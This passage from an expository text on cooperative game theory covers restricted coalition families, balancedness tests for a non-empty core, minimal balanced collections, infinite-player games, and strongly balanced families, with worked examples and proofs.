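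The coalitions listed for the precedence rule are the complements of those allowed under the every-superior rule, counting the empty set. This is always true, because a coalition contains all its members' superiors exactly when the players outside it include all their subordinates. Turning the organisation chart upside down also converts one model into the other. Precedence constraints and the every-superior rule therefore produce the same kinds of families of coalitions and differ only in who depends on whom.

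The core depends on whether a clerk needs the consent of one manager or both. Suppose the clerk's work is worth 1 and the other players earn nothing by themselves. If both managers must consent, only N earns the 1, and a manager can receive any amount from 0 to 1 in the core. If one manager's consent is enough, the other three players can earn the 1 without the second manager, so both managers get 0. *On Hierarchies and Communication* (van den Brink, 2006) compares the two rules to Sah and Stiglitz's distinction between hierarchies, where everyone must accept a project, and polyarchies, where one acceptance is enough. The two rules are the same when no player has more than one direct superior.

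Under the every-superior rule, the union and intersection of two feasible coalitions are also feasible, because each coalition contains all the superiors of each of its members. Derks and Gilles (1995), in *Hierarchical Organization Structures and Constraints on Coalition Formation*, proved the converse, that any family of coalitions that contains N and the empty set and is closed under union and intersection comes from some permission structure.

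The proof reconstructs the hierarchy from the family of feasible coalitions. For each player i, let D(i) be the intersection of all feasible coalitions that contain i. Since the family is closed under intersection, D(i) is the smallest feasible coalition containing i. The superiors of i are then defined as the other players in D(i).

If S is feasible, it contains D(i) for each of its members i, so it contains all their superiors. Conversely, if S contains all its members' superiors, it contains D(i) for each member i. S is then the union of these sets, so it is feasible because the family is closed under union. The permission structure therefore allows exactly the coalitions in the original family.

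The theorem covers any list of rules of the form "this player only with that one", including chains of command and the treaty under which one state may join only if another does. It does not cover rules with a choice, such as the rule that the clerk needs the consent of at least one manager. Under that rule {1,2,4} and {1,3,4} are feasible, but their intersection {1,4}, the director and the clerk, is not, because the clerk has no manager's consent.

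The theorem holds only if two players are allowed to have vetoes over each other, which Gilles and colleagues ruled out. Suppose the only feasible coalitions are {1,2} and N. Then D(1) and D(2) are both {1,2}, and players 1 and 2 are each other's superiors, like two partners who must both sign every cheque. Derks and Gilles showed that a strict hierarchy, without such loops, is possible exactly when, for any two players, some feasible coalition contains one but not the other.

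### Coalitions that grow or shrink one player at a time

Researchers have also studied families of coalitions defined by properties such as whether feasible coalitions can merge, without specifying why other coalitions cannot form. In an antimatroid, any two feasible coalitions can merge, and every non-empty feasible coalition has a member who can leave without making the rest infeasible. Strict hierarchies are antimatroids, whether a player needs approval from every superior or just one. Some voting arrangements that neither kind of hierarchy can represent are also antimatroids. For example, three board members (players 1, 2 and 3) may act in any combination, but an employee (player 4) needs the approval of at least two of them. The feasible coalitions are then the seven non-empty groups of board members, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} and N. Algaba and van den Brink give a version with two employees.

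In a convex geometry, the players common to two feasible coalitions can act together, and every feasible coalition except N can admit some outsider and remain feasible. The connected coalitions of a tree are an example, since a connected group can always admit a neighbour. Replacing every coalition in an antimatroid with the set of players it leaves out produces a convex geometry, and the same operation turns a convex geometry into an antimatroid.

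Augmenting systems, which Bilbao introduced in 2003, include antimatroids and the connected coalitions of every graph. In an augmenting system, the union of two overlapping feasible coalitions is also feasible. If one feasible coalition contains another, the smaller can grow into the larger by adding one player at a time, with every intermediate coalition feasible. This is useful for marginal vectors, which assign payoffs to players in order of arrival and therefore require each group of early arrivals to have a worth.

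Even if players can leave the grand coalition N one at a time, a smaller coalition may not be able to grow into N one player at a time. Algaba and van den Brink describe a society of explorers, who go out alone or in groups, and a society of careful people, who meet the explorers only if all the careful people go. With one explorer, player 1, and two careful people, players 2 and 3, the feasible coalitions are the three single players, {2,3} and N. From N, the explorer can leave, then player 3, then player 2. But neither player 2 nor player 3 can join the explorer without the other, so this family is not an augmenting system.

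In a partition system, every single-player coalition is feasible, and so is the union of any two overlapping feasible coalitions. The maximal feasible coalitions inside any group therefore partition that group, as the restricted game requires. The connected coalitions of any graph form a partition system, but the explorer example shows that not every partition system comes from a graph.

### Which families come from a graph

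Van den Brink showed that a family containing the empty set consists of the connected coalitions of some graph exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Every player belongs to at least one feasible coalition.
- If two feasible coalitions share a member, their union is feasible.
- In every feasible coalition of two or more players, there are at least two members who could each leave the others feasible.

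The condition on leaving reflects the fact that contact is mutual. If players 1 and 2 can talk to each other, either can leave and the other can remain alone. In a hierarchy, the clerk can leave the director, but the director cannot leave the clerk, because the clerk cannot act alone. The explorer family also fails the condition, because only the explorer can leave N. If N is dropped from the family, the housing market meets the conditions on membership and leaving, but overlapping pairs cannot merge. The condition on membership excludes players who belong to no coalition, since even an isolated point in a graph is a coalition of one.

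Every graph meets the condition about leaving, because any connected coalition can be reduced to a tree by deleting links on cycles. A tree with at least two players has at least two end players, each with a single link, and removing any one of them leaves the others connected. Van den Brink's 2006 proof instead removes neighbours on a cycle, which can fail if another player is connected to the rest only through one of them. The tree argument repairs that step, so the theorem is still correct.

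Conversely, suppose a family meets the conditions, and link two players whenever they form a feasible pair. We first show that every feasible coalition S is connected. This is immediate if S has one or two players. If S is larger, it has two members, i and j, such that removing either one leaves a feasible coalition. Assume by induction that smaller feasible coalitions are connected. Then S without i and S without j are both connected, and they share a third player, so S is connected.

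Conversely, a connected coalition of two or more players is a union of links, which we can add in an order where each overlaps the ones before it. Each link is feasible, so by the condition on overlapping unions, the coalition formed at each step is feasible too. Single players are also feasible. Any player i belongs to some feasible coalition, and while others remain, at least one of the two members who can leave is not i. The others can therefore leave one at a time until only i remains.

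A graph has no cycles if, for any two players, there is at most one feasible coalition that those two, and nobody else, can leave. The four-player cycle violates this condition because players 1 and 3 are the only ones who can leave {1,2,3} and also the only ones who can leave {1,3,4}. A graph that meets the condition is a tree if every two players also belong to a common feasible coalition.

Van den Brink used the theorem to criticise Demange's *On Group Stability in Hierarchies and Networks* (2004), which found stable payoffs for superadditive games in organisations shaped like a tree. Demange allowed a team to form if, for any two members, one is above the other or they have a common superior in the team, and everyone between them is also in the team. A manager and a clerk who reports to that manager can therefore act without the director. Those teams are exactly the connected coalitions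 of the tree, so van den Brink concluded that the result concerns communication, not hierarchy. The mathematics still holds, but the objection affects how the result can be interpreted for firms, because an organisation in which teams need the director's consent has a different feasible family.

In an antimatroid, unlike in a graph, any two feasible coalitions can merge even if they have no common member, but only one member of a coalition needs to be able to leave. Only the family of all coalitions meets the stronger version of both conditions, because if every player is feasible alone and any two feasible coalitions can merge, every coalition is feasible.

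### The models side by side

"Overlapping" in the table below means that the union of two feasible coalitions is guaranteed to be feasible only if they share a member. The rows for graphs apply to connected graphs.

| Model | Closed under union | Closed under intersection | Single players feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected coalitions of a graph | Overlapping | Only if cycle-complete | All |
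| Connected coalitions of a tree | Overlapping | Yes | All |
| Conferences or hypergraphs | Overlapping | Not always | Depends on the application |
| Consecutive coalitions | Overlapping | Yes | All |
| Buyer–seller pairs | No | Yes | All |
| Coalitions of limited size | No | Yes | All |
| Precedence constraints | Yes | Yes | Those without subordinates |
| Permission from every superior | Yes | Yes | Those without superiors |
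| Permission from one superior | Yes | Not always | Those without superiors |
| Antimatroid | Yes | Not always | At least one |
| Convex geometry | Not always | Yes | At least one |
| Augmenting system | Overlapping | Not always | At least one |
| Partition system | Overlapping | Not always | All |

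## When a given game has a stable payoff

Whether the core is empty depends on which coalitions can form and what they are worth. One test determines whether the core is empty for every game with finitely many players and every feasible family that contains the grand coalition. Olga Bondareva (1963) and Lloyd Shapley (1967) independently published the test for games in which all coalitions can form, and Faigle extended it to restricted families in 1989. The proof uses linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum subject to linear inequalities.

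### The lowest total that satisfies every coalition

Suppose a sponsor wants to pay the players just enough that no feasible coalition would gain by leaving. The sponsor's problem is to

minimise x(N), subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S in F.

Large enough payoffs satisfy all the inequalities, and since N is in F, the total cannot fall below v(N). A lowest total therefore exists. If it equals v(N), the sponsor's payoff vector is in the core. If it is higher, the core is empty, because a core vector would satisfy all the inequalities with a total of v(N).

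Adding up inequalities gives lower bounds on the total, as it did for the three pairs in the majority game. In general, choose a weight λ(S) ≥ 0 for each feasible coalition so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. Then

Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ Σ λ(S)x(S) = x(N),

where the sums run over F. The last step holds because player i's payoff occurs in x(S) for every coalition S that contains i, and those coalitions have a total weight of 1. Searching for the highest such bound is a linear programme too, known as the dual:

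maximise Σ λ(S)v(S), subject to λ(S) ≥ 0 and, for every player, weights that sum to 1.

The coalitions with positive weight form a balanced collection. If a coalition earns its worth in proportion to the effort its members give it, λ(S) can be read as the share of their effort that the members of S devote to S. Everyone can put all their effort into N, so the highest bound is at least v(N). If another balanced collection has a weighted total worth greater than v(N), the core is empty.

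The converse also holds by the theorem, so the core is non-empty exactly when no balanced collection of feasible coalitions has a weighted total worth above v(N). A game that meets this condition is called balanced.

To prove the converse, suppose the game is balanced. Each way of putting non-negative weights on the feasible coalitions, whether or not they sum to 1 for each player, produces a list of n + 1 numbers: the total weight on each of the n players, followed by the weighted total worth. Let K be the set of all these lists. It is convex, and because F is finite it also contains its own boundary. For any ε > 0, the list (1, …, 1, v(N) + ε) lies outside K, since it would describe a balanced collection worth more than v(N). A plane through the origin therefore separates this list from K. This means that there are numbers y₁, …, yₙ and t with

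y(S) ≥ t·v(S) for every feasible S, and y(N) < t·(v(N) + ε).

Applying the first inequality to N gives t·v(N) ≤ y(N) < t·v(N) + tε, so t is positive. Dividing every yᵢ by t gives a payoff vector x with x(S) ≥ v(S) for every feasible S and x(N) < v(N) + ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the sponsor's lowest total is v(N), and the core is non-empty.

The argument works for any set F of feasible coalitions that includes N, but the weights on the coalitions containing each player must sum to exactly 1, not "at most 1". Suppose a subsidiary, player 2, cannot act without its parent company, player 1. The parent alone is worth 1 and the two together are worth 0. The core contains (1, −1), and the only balanced collection is N by itself, so the game passes the test. If player 2 were allowed to sit idle, the parent alone would count as a balanced collection worth 1, and the test would wrongly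 report an empty core. Schmeidler's 1967 paper on games with infinitely many players allowed weights that sum to less than 1. Bartl and Pintér (2022), in *On Balanced Games with Infinitely Many Players*, point out that this makes no difference for the non-negative games Schmeidler studied, in which any coalition's complement can also form, because the idle players could always form their own coalition and earn at least 0.

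### The majority game again

When every pair can form, the three pairs with weight 1/2 each are a balanced collection worth 3/2. A stable division therefore exists only if the three players together have at least 3/2 to divide, instead of 1.

With {1,3} removed, let a, b, c and d be the weights of {1,2}, {2,3}, {2} and N. Player 2's weights must sum to 1, so a + b + c + d = 1. Player 1 has b + c left over, which can only go to {1}, and player 3 has a + c left over, which can only go to {3}. Any choice of weights is therefore a mixture of four partitions: {1,2} with {3} in proportion a, {1} with {2,3} in proportion b, all three players alone in proportion c, and N in proportion d. These partitions are worth 1, 1, 0 and 1, so no mixture is worth more than 1. The core is therefore non-empty, which agrees with the single vector (0, 1, 0) found earlier.

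### Minimal balanced collections

The weights can be chosen in infinitely many ways, but only the minimal balanced collections need checking, and there are finitely many of them. A balanced collection is minimal if no smaller collection within it is balanced. The six for three players are the five partitions of the player set and the collection of all three pairs.

Suppose a balanced collection with weights λ contains a smaller balanced collection with weights μ. Let t be the largest number for which λ − tμ has no negative weights. Then t is less than 1, because subtracting all of μ would bring each player's total to 0 while the coalitions outside the smaller collection kept their positive weights, so some other weight would be negative. Dividing λ − tμ by 1 − t gives new weights that again sum to 1 for each player and use at least one fewer coalition. The original weights are therefore a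 weighted average of μ and the new weights, both of which use fewer coalitions. Repeating this splits any balanced collection into minimal ones, and its worth is a weighted average of theirs. If its worth exceeds v(N), so does the worth of at least one of the minimal collections.

A minimal collection has unique weights and at most as many members as there are players. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2022), in *Core stability and other applications of minimal balanced collections*, state the theorem in this sharper form and add that no minimal collection except {N} can be left out of the test. The same is true for a restricted family. Suppose N is worth 0, each coalition in one minimal collection other than {N} is worth 1, and every other feasible coalition has a huge loss. Any other minimal collection, apart from {N}, includes at least one loss-making coalition, so only the chosen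 collection shows that the core is empty.

The weights are also always fractions, because they solve linear equations whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. The condition can therefore be stated without weights, as Faigle did. Suppose a collection of feasible coalitions, possibly with repeats, includes every player exactly m times. The core is non-empty exactly when the total worth of every such collection, for every m, is at most m·v(N). In the majority game, the three pairs include every player twice, and their total worth of 3 exceeds 2·v(N) = 2, so the core is empty.

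Dividing the number of repetitions by m turns Faigle's selections into weights, so a balanced game passes Faigle's test. Conversely, multiplying the weights of a minimal collection by a common denominator turns them into numbers of repetitions. For example, the collection {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3,4} has weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so taking each pair once and the triple twice covers all four players three times. A game that passes Faigle's test therefore passes on every minimal collection, which is enough to make it balanced.

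### How many collections there are

In 1965 Peleg described a way to build the minimal collections for n + 1 players from those for n. The new player joins some of the coalitions in an old collection. If the weights of those coalitions sum to 1, the result is a new minimal collection. If they sum to less, the new player can form a single-player coalition with the missing weight, or sometimes join another coalition for part of its weight, which then appears both with and without the new player. The remaining case mixes two old collections in the proportion that gives the new player a total weight of exactly 1. For two players, one minimal collection consists of {1} and {2}, and the other of {1,2} alone. Mixing them equally and adding player 3 to {1} and {2} gives the three pairs, each with weight 1/2.

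Laplace Mermoud and colleagues turned the method into a computer program and suggested adapting it to a restricted family by discarding collections as they arise. Their rule keeps a coalition if it is a subset of a feasible one. This is too lenient because every coalition is a subset of N, so {1,3} would survive in the majority game. A stricter rule that works keeps a coalition only if it is the intersection of some feasible coalition with the set of players added so far. Once all players have been added, only feasible coalitions pass.

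The table gives the numbers when every coalition can form. The counts of minimal collections come from *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025). The 2022 program had output 201,076 for six players.

| Players | Coalitions | Partitions | Minimal balanced collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 42 |
| 5 | 31 | 52 | 1,292 |
| 6 | 63 | 203 | 200,214 |

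For large n the number is close to 2^(n² − n + 1)/n!. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues obtained this formula in January 2026 in *On the closest balanced game*, and Bludov and Zuev later proved it independently. The formula is inaccurate for small n. For six players it gives about 3 million, some fifteen times the true number. Bludov and Zuev also proved a lower bound that holds for every n. For ten players, who form only 1,023 coalitions, this bound exceeds 10¹⁷.

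### Running the test

A linear programming solver does not need a list of the minimal balanced collections. The sponsor's problem has one variable per player and one inequality per feasible coalition, so ten players who can only form consecutive coalitions need ten variables and 55 inequalities. Bludov and Zuev show that, for any feasible family, the minimal balanced collections correspond one to one to the corner points of the region of allowed dual weights. A linear function on such a region reaches its maximum at a corner, and a solver finds a best corner without visiting all of them.

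In a four-company example from Garcia-Segador and colleagues, companies 1 to 4 are worth 32, 25, 27 and 16 alone. The pairs are worth 46 for {1,2}, 46 for {1,3}, 38 for {1,4}, 49 for {2,3}, 26 for {2,4} and 54 for {3,4}. The triples are worth 95 for {1,2,3}, 79 for {1,2,4}, 64 for {1,3,4} and 88 for {2,3,4}, and all four companies together are worth 100. A solver returns 120 as the lowest total that satisfies every coalition, for example with the payoffs (32, 34, 35, 19). The balanced collection that proves this is the partition into {1} and {2,3,4}, which is worth 32 + 88 = 120.

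If a competition authority forbids {2,3,4}, the lowest total falls to 114, with the payoffs (33, 27, 35, 19), and the core is still empty. These payoffs satisfy every inequality, so 114 is enough. The proof that no lower total is enough now uses the collection {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {3,4} with weight 1/2 each, which is worth (95 + 79 + 54)/2 = 114. Both steps can be checked without the solver. No partition of the companies into permitted coalitions is worth more than 111, so checking partitions alone would understate the shortfall.

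Garcia-Segador and colleagues ran into the same choice when they looked for the game with a non-empty core that lies closest to a given one. Written with one constraint per minimal collection, the problem was hopeless beyond a few players. Adding one payoff variable per player cut the number of constraints to roughly the number of coalitions, and they could then solve it for up to 12 players. (A faster algorithm of theirs reaches 20.)

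Lists of minimal collections are still useful for small games because one list serves every game with the same players and feasible family. In *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, the published successor to the 2022 paper, the same three researchers generated all the collections for up to seven players and reported that using them to check many properties of games was faster than linear programming. Peleg's method becomes inefficient beyond seven players, according to *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024). Some games, such as convex games, have a simpler test. Games without side payments need a different theorem, due to Herbert Scarf.

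### Infinitely many players

The proof relied on F being finite, so it can fail when there are infinitely many players. The payoffs of single players then need not determine what an infinite coalition gets, so Bartl and Pintér replace the payoff vector with a function μ. It gives the total paid to each feasible coalition and to every coalition that can be built from feasible ones by taking unions and complements. The function must be additive, so that two coalitions without common members get the sum of their payments when they merge, and bounded, so that no payment or debt exceeds some fixed limit.

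Their example of a balanced game with an empty core has players 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The feasible coalitions and their worths are:

- {1}, worth 2;
- {1,n} for each n ≥ 2, worth 2 + 1/n;
- everyone except player 1, worth 0;
- N, worth 2.

The paper prints the worth of N as 1, but the separate worths of player 1 and the coalition of all the other players sum to 2, so the game fails the ordinary test. If N is worth 2 instead, the example works as Bartl and Pintér intend.

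The game passes the test. A balanced collection has finitely many members, so it includes only finitely many of the pairs {1,n}, and some player is in none of them. That player's weights come only from N and the coalition of everyone except player 1, so those two weights sum to 1. Every player n other than player 1 also belongs to both coalitions, so each pair {1,n} must have weight zero. The only balanced collections are therefore N, the partition into player 1 and the rest, and mixtures of these, and all of them are worth 2.

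Yet no bounded μ meets every coalition's demand. Player 1 must get at least 2 and the other players together at least 0, and since the total is 2, they get exactly these amounts. The pair {1,n} then requires player n to get at least 1/n, so players 2 to m together get at least 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which grows without limit as m increases. Any finite number of the demands can be met together, but meeting them all requires unbounded payments. Player 1 gets 2 and each other player n gets exactly 1/n, while the players after m have a group debt that grows with m and that no single one of them owes. The core is therefore empty under the usual definition, which does not allow such payments, but not if they are allowed.

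Bartl and Pintér proved that the ordinary test works if the complement of every feasible coalition and the union of any two feasible coalitions are feasible, and the worths have a lower limit L. Under any payoff in the core, each feasible coalition and its complement then get at least L, so no feasible coalition can get more than v(N) − L. For any finite list of feasible coalitions, one can treat players who belong to exactly the same ones as a single player and apply the finite theorem. Because the payments are bounded, a compactness argument then extends the solution from finite lists to all feasible coalitions.

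The lower limit is necessary. Cornet and Pintér (2026) give an example in *On the Nonemptiness of the Core* where any coalition of k players is worth k, any coalition of all but k players is worth −k, and N is worth 0. Every balanced collection is worth 0, but each player must receive at least 1, so no bounded payoff is stable.

In the example with the pairs, all feasible worths are at least 0, but the coalition of everyone after player m is missing, so no constraint keeps its total payoff from being negative. Bartl and Pintér therefore strengthened the test. They call a game bounded-balanced if one can assign worths to the missing coalitions so that the enlarged game is balanced and its worths have a lower limit. For a game whose feasible worths have a lower limit, the core is non-empty exactly when the game is bounded-balanced.

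The example fails this condition. Take one copy of each pair {1,n} for n from 2 to m, one copy of the coalition of everyone after m, and m − 2 copies of the coalition of everyone except player 1. Every player belongs to exactly m − 1 of these coalitions, counting copies, so in a balanced game their total worth is at most 2(m − 1). The pairs alone are worth 2(m − 1) + 1/2 + … + 1/m, so the coalition of everyone after m must be worth at most −(1/2 + … + 1/m). That sum grows without limit as m grows, so the worths of these coalitions have no lower limit.

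The stronger condition is correct but much less convenient than the original test. It requires suitable worths to exist for infinitely many missing coalitions, and finding them can be about as hard as finding a stable payoff. Given any μ in the core, μ(S) can serve as the worth of each missing coalition S. With finitely many players there is always a lower limit, and the condition is equivalent to Faigle's.

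### A proof from asset pricing

Cornet and Pintér proved the theorem for infinitely many players in a different way in November 2026. They started from a version of the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. In that theorem, assets have prices today and pay amounts tomorrow that depend on which of several possible states of the world occurs. An arbitrage is a set of trades that brings in money today and costs nothing tomorrow in any state. If there is no arbitrage and prices satisfy a boundedness condition, then one can assign a value to money in each state so that no asset is worth more than its price.

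A game can be translated into a market in which each player is a state and each coalition S is an asset that pays 1 if the state is in S and nothing otherwise. The asset's price is v(N) − v(N without S), the most that S can get in the core, since the other players have to get at least their own worth. A valuation that never exceeds these prices is a core payoff.

In the majority game, the asset for state 1 costs nothing, because players 2 and 3 can claim the whole prize, and the same holds for the other two states. A trader can get all three assets for free and sell, for 1, an asset that pays 1 in every state. The three free assets together also pay 1 in every state, so they cover the debt. This is an arbitrage, so there is no consistent valuation and the core is empty. If the pair {1,3} cannot form, the asset for state 2 has no price. Every asset on sale that pays in state 2 costs 1, so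 the trade no longer makes money.

Cornet and Pintér also price assets that pay several different amounts by splitting each asset into layers. An asset that pays 2 in state 1, 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 3 is split into one that pays 1 in states 1 and 2 and one that pays 1 only in state 1, and its price is the sum of theirs. This way of extending a game from coalitions to payoffs is called the Choquet extension. They show that a balanced game leads to prices without arbitrage, which implies that a core payoff exists.

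Bartl and Pintér had already proved this result for families closed under unions and complements. The new contributions are the connection and assumptions weaker than those in Cornet's own derivation from asset pricing a year earlier. That derivation required the family to be closed under unions of infinite sequences of coalitions and the game to be of bounded variation, which is a stricter condition than a lower limit on the worths. The new proof needs neither requirement, but it does not cover an arbitrary feasible family because the layers of an asset may correspond to coalitions that cannot form and therefore have no price.

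## Families of coalitions that guarantee a stable payoff

Testing whether a game is balanced requires knowing the worth of every feasible coalition. People who decide which coalitions can form, for instance by passing a law or choosing who will deal with whom, usually do not know these worths, which may also change after the decision. They would like to know whether a family of feasible coalitions guarantees a stable payoff whatever the worths turn out to be.

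If every player can act alone, no family of feasible coalitions guarantees a stable payoff for all games. For example, the two farmers who earn less after merging their farms have no stable way to divide the proceeds. A guarantee therefore requires a condition on the coalitions' worths. The mildest is that no partition of N into feasible coalitions is worth more than N, or p(N) = v(N) in the notation of the partitioning game. Demange (2005), in *Group formation*, calls a grand coalition that meets this condition universally efficient.

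As already shown, every superadditive game on a connected graph meets the condition. Superadditivity is not enough in a housing market with three sellers and three buyers, because the union of two buyer–seller pairs is not feasible. Superadditivity therefore does not relate the worth of N to the combined worth of the three pairs, and the condition has to be imposed separately.

### When every balanced collection contains a partition

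Kaneko and Wooders found which families guarantee a non-empty core under this condition, and Le Breton and colleagues later named them strongly balanced. A family is strongly balanced if every balanced collection of its coalitions contains a partition of N. When every single player is feasible, a family is strongly balanced if and only if every game on it with p(N) = v(N) has a non-empty core. Kaneko (1980), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Nonemptiness of the Cores*, had already given a condition on the family that also covers games without side payments.

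Suppose first that the family is strongly balanced, meaning that every balanced collection in it contains a partition of N. A partition is itself a balanced collection, with weight 1 on each coalition, and a minimal balanced collection contains no smaller one. Every minimal balanced collection in the family is therefore a partition. To show that the core is non-empty, we only need to check these minimal collections. Since p(N) = v(N), no partition is worth more than v(N), so the core is non-empty.

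Now suppose that a balanced collection B contains no partition of N. Let each coalition in B be worth its number of members and every other coalition except N be worth 0. The weighted total worth of B is then n, the number of players, because the weights of the coalitions containing each player sum to 1. Any partition of N into smaller coalitions includes at least one coalition outside B, so it is worth at most n − 1. Let v(N) be the largest worth of any such partition. Then p(N) = v(N), but B is worth more than v(N), so the core is empty. The game may not be superadditive, but replacing the worth of each feasible S with p(S) makes it so. This lowers no worth and keeps p(N) at most n − 1, so the core is still empty.

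With three players and all pairs feasible, B consists of the three pairs, and this construction gives the majority game with a prize of 2.

Removing coalitions from a strongly balanced family leaves it strongly balanced, because any balanced collection from the smaller family is also one from the larger family and so contains a partition. Banning some coalitions therefore never destroys the guarantee, but allowing new ones can. Adding N never destroys it, because any collection that includes N contains the partition {N}.

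Demange's *Stable outcomes in simple cooperative games* (2024) shows that a family does not guarantee a stable payoff if it has three coalitions that overlap pairwise but have no member in common. Suppose each of the three is worth 0.9, as is every feasible coalition that contains one of them, except N, which is worth 1. All other coalitions are worth 0. Two coalitions that each contain one of the three must overlap, so no partition is worth more than 1. Core payoffs cannot be negative, and each player belongs to at most two of the three coalitions, so the three coalitions' payoffs add up to at most 2. In the core they would have to add up to at least 2.7, so the core is empty.

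A family without such a triple can still fail to guarantee a stable payoff. Suppose five students sit in a ring and each will share a room only with a neighbour. No three of the five possible pairs form such a triple. But the five pairs, each with weight 1/2, form a balanced collection that contains no partition, because five students cannot split into pairs.

### Connected coalitions

Le Breton and colleagues proved that the connected coalitions of a graph form a strongly balanced family exactly when the graph has no cycle.

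A cycle removes the guarantee of a stable payoff. If a cycle has k players, where k is at least 3, any k − 1 of them are connected, because removing one player from a cycle leaves a path. There are k such coalitions, and each player on the cycle belongs to k − 1 of them. These coalitions, with a weight of 1/(k − 1) each, form a balanced collection together with any players outside the cycle acting alone. The collection contains no partition, since any two of the k coalitions overlap and none of them includes the whole cycle.

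For example, suppose any k − 1 players on a ring of k earn 1, and all k together also earn 1. The balanced collection is worth k/(k − 1), which is more than 1, so the core is empty. A subsidy of 1/(k − 1) would be enough to restore it, because each player could then have 1/(k − 1). When k = 3, the ring is a triangle and this is the majority game. Every coalition in a triangle is connected, so the example also shows that a stable payoff is not guaranteed even when the unions and intersections of overlapping coalitions are all feasible.

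The proof for graphs without cycles uses the fact that if some coalition in a balanced collection contains player i but not player j, then another contains j but not i. The weights of the coalitions containing i sum to 1, as do the weights of those containing j. Coalitions containing both players add the same amount to each sum, so those containing i but not j have the same total weight as those containing j but not i, and if one group has positive weight, so does the other.

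Let C be any coalition in a balanced collection of connected coalitions on a tree. If C is not N, some player k outside C is linked to a player j in C. Since C contains j but not k, the collection must have another coalition D that contains k but not j. C and D are disjoint, because a common member would be connected to j inside C and to k inside D, and the link between j and k would then close a cycle. The union of C and D is connected, so if it is not N, the same step adds a third coalition, and so on until the chosen coalitions form a partition of N. If the graph consists of several separate trees, the same argument applies to each tree.

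Suppose five players have the links 1–2, 1–3, 3–4 and 3–5. The coalitions {1,3,4}, {1,2}, {3,5}, {2}, {4} and {5}, each with weight 1/2, form a balanced collection. Starting with {1,3,4}, the procedure has to add a coalition that contains 2 but not 1, which is {2}, and one that contains 5 but not 3, which is {5}. Starting with {1,2}, it adds {3,5} and then {4}. The collection is an equal mixture of the two resulting partitions.

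When players are ranked, the coalitions of consecutive players are the connected coalitions of a line, so they also guarantee a stable payoff, as Greenberg and Weber showed in 1986. On a line, the procedure works from left to right. It takes a coalition that contains player 1, then one that begins just after the first ends, and continues to the last player. Le Breton and colleagues list several settings with such an order, including parties ranked from left to right and firms that choose their location or the variety of product they sell. The guarantee fails on a cycle, for example when players around a circular lake can form coalitions only along the shore.

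### Buyers and sellers

Buyer-seller pairs also form a strongly balanced family, although overlapping pairs cannot merge. Le Breton and colleagues proved this with Birkhoff's theorem, which states that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. A doubly stochastic matrix is a square table of non-negative numbers in which every row and column sums to 1. A permutation matrix is a doubly stochastic matrix of zeros and ones, so it has exactly one 1 in each row and column.

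For sellers A and B and buyers C and D, the collection {A,C}, {A,D}, {B,C}, {B} and {D} is balanced with a weight of 1/2 on each coalition. In the table below, each pair's weight is in the two cells where its members' rows and columns meet, and each single player's weight is on the diagonal.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **B** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **C** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
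| **D** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each row sums to 1 because the collection is balanced, and each column does too because the table is symmetric. The table is the average of two permutation matrices. One matches A with C and leaves B and D unmatched, and the other matches A with D and B with C. With the gains from trade used earlier (6 for A and C, 4 for A and D, 5 for B and C), these matchings are worth 6 and 9, so the collection is worth their average, 7.5.

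The argument is the same for any number of traders. Each of the permutation matrices that make up the table has ones only where the table has a positive number, so every match it contains is a coalition in the collection. Each seller's row shows either a buyer or the seller alone, and each buyer's column shows either a seller or the buyer alone. Together these matches divide all the traders into disjoint coalitions. One has to ignore the part of the matrix with buyers' rows and sellers' columns, because a permutation matrix need not be symmetric and that part could match the same people differently, with A assigned to C in one half and to D in the other.

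When only pairs and single players can form coalitions, the guarantee depends only on whether the graph linking players who can pair up has a cycle of odd length. If it has none, the players can be divided into two sides with every pair going across, and the matrix argument applies. If it has one, the pairs along the cycle, each with weight 1/2, contain no partition of its players, so the guarantee fails, as in the ring of five students. Four students in a ring who can share rooms with their neighbours therefore always have a stable arrangement if roommates can pay each other. Four players in a ring are not guaranteed one if all connected coalitions can form, because coalitions of three can then compete as well.

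### A colouring test

Mathematicians had already studied these families as normal hypergraphs. A family of coalitions is a hypergraph, and Le Breton and colleagues proved that if every single-player coalition is feasible, the family is strongly balanced exactly when the hypergraph is normal. Normality is about colouring coalitions so that any two with a common member have different colours.

One can think of coalitions as meetings and colours as days. Two meetings with a common member must take place on different days, so a player with m meetings needs at least m days. A family is normal if every selection of its meetings can be scheduled in as many days as the busiest player has meetings in that selection.

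For the line 1–2–3, the feasible coalitions are the three single players, {1,2}, {2,3} and N. Player 2 belongs to four of them, and four days are enough:

- Monday: {1,2} and {3}
- Tuesday: {2,3} and {1}
- Wednesday: {2}
- Thursday: {1,2,3}

If the pair {1,3} can form, the family is no longer normal. When {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} all meet, each player has two meetings, but the timetable needs three days because any two of the meetings share a player. The family for the four-player cycle is not normal either. When its four coalitions of three players all meet, each player has three meetings, but the timetable needs four days because any two of the meetings share a player.

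If a family is strongly balanced, any list of its coalitions can be split into m groups of disjoint coalitions, where m is the largest number of coalitions on the list that any one player belongs to. The proof first adds single-player coalitions until every player belongs to exactly m. The extended list is balanced, with weight 1/m on each coalition, so it contains a partition of the players. Removing that partition leaves every player in m − 1 coalitions, and the remaining list is balanced with weight 1/(m − 1). Repeating this step until the list is empty gives m partitions, which become the required groups once the added single-player coalitions are dropped.

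In the other direction, replacing weights with repetitions, as Faigle does, turns a minimal balanced collection into a list in which every player has exactly m meetings, for some m. If m days are enough, every player is in exactly one meeting each day, so each day's meetings are a partition of N. The list may repeat a meeting, whereas the definition of normality counts each meeting once. A theorem that László Lovász published in 1972 shows that normality still guarantees m days are enough when meetings repeat.

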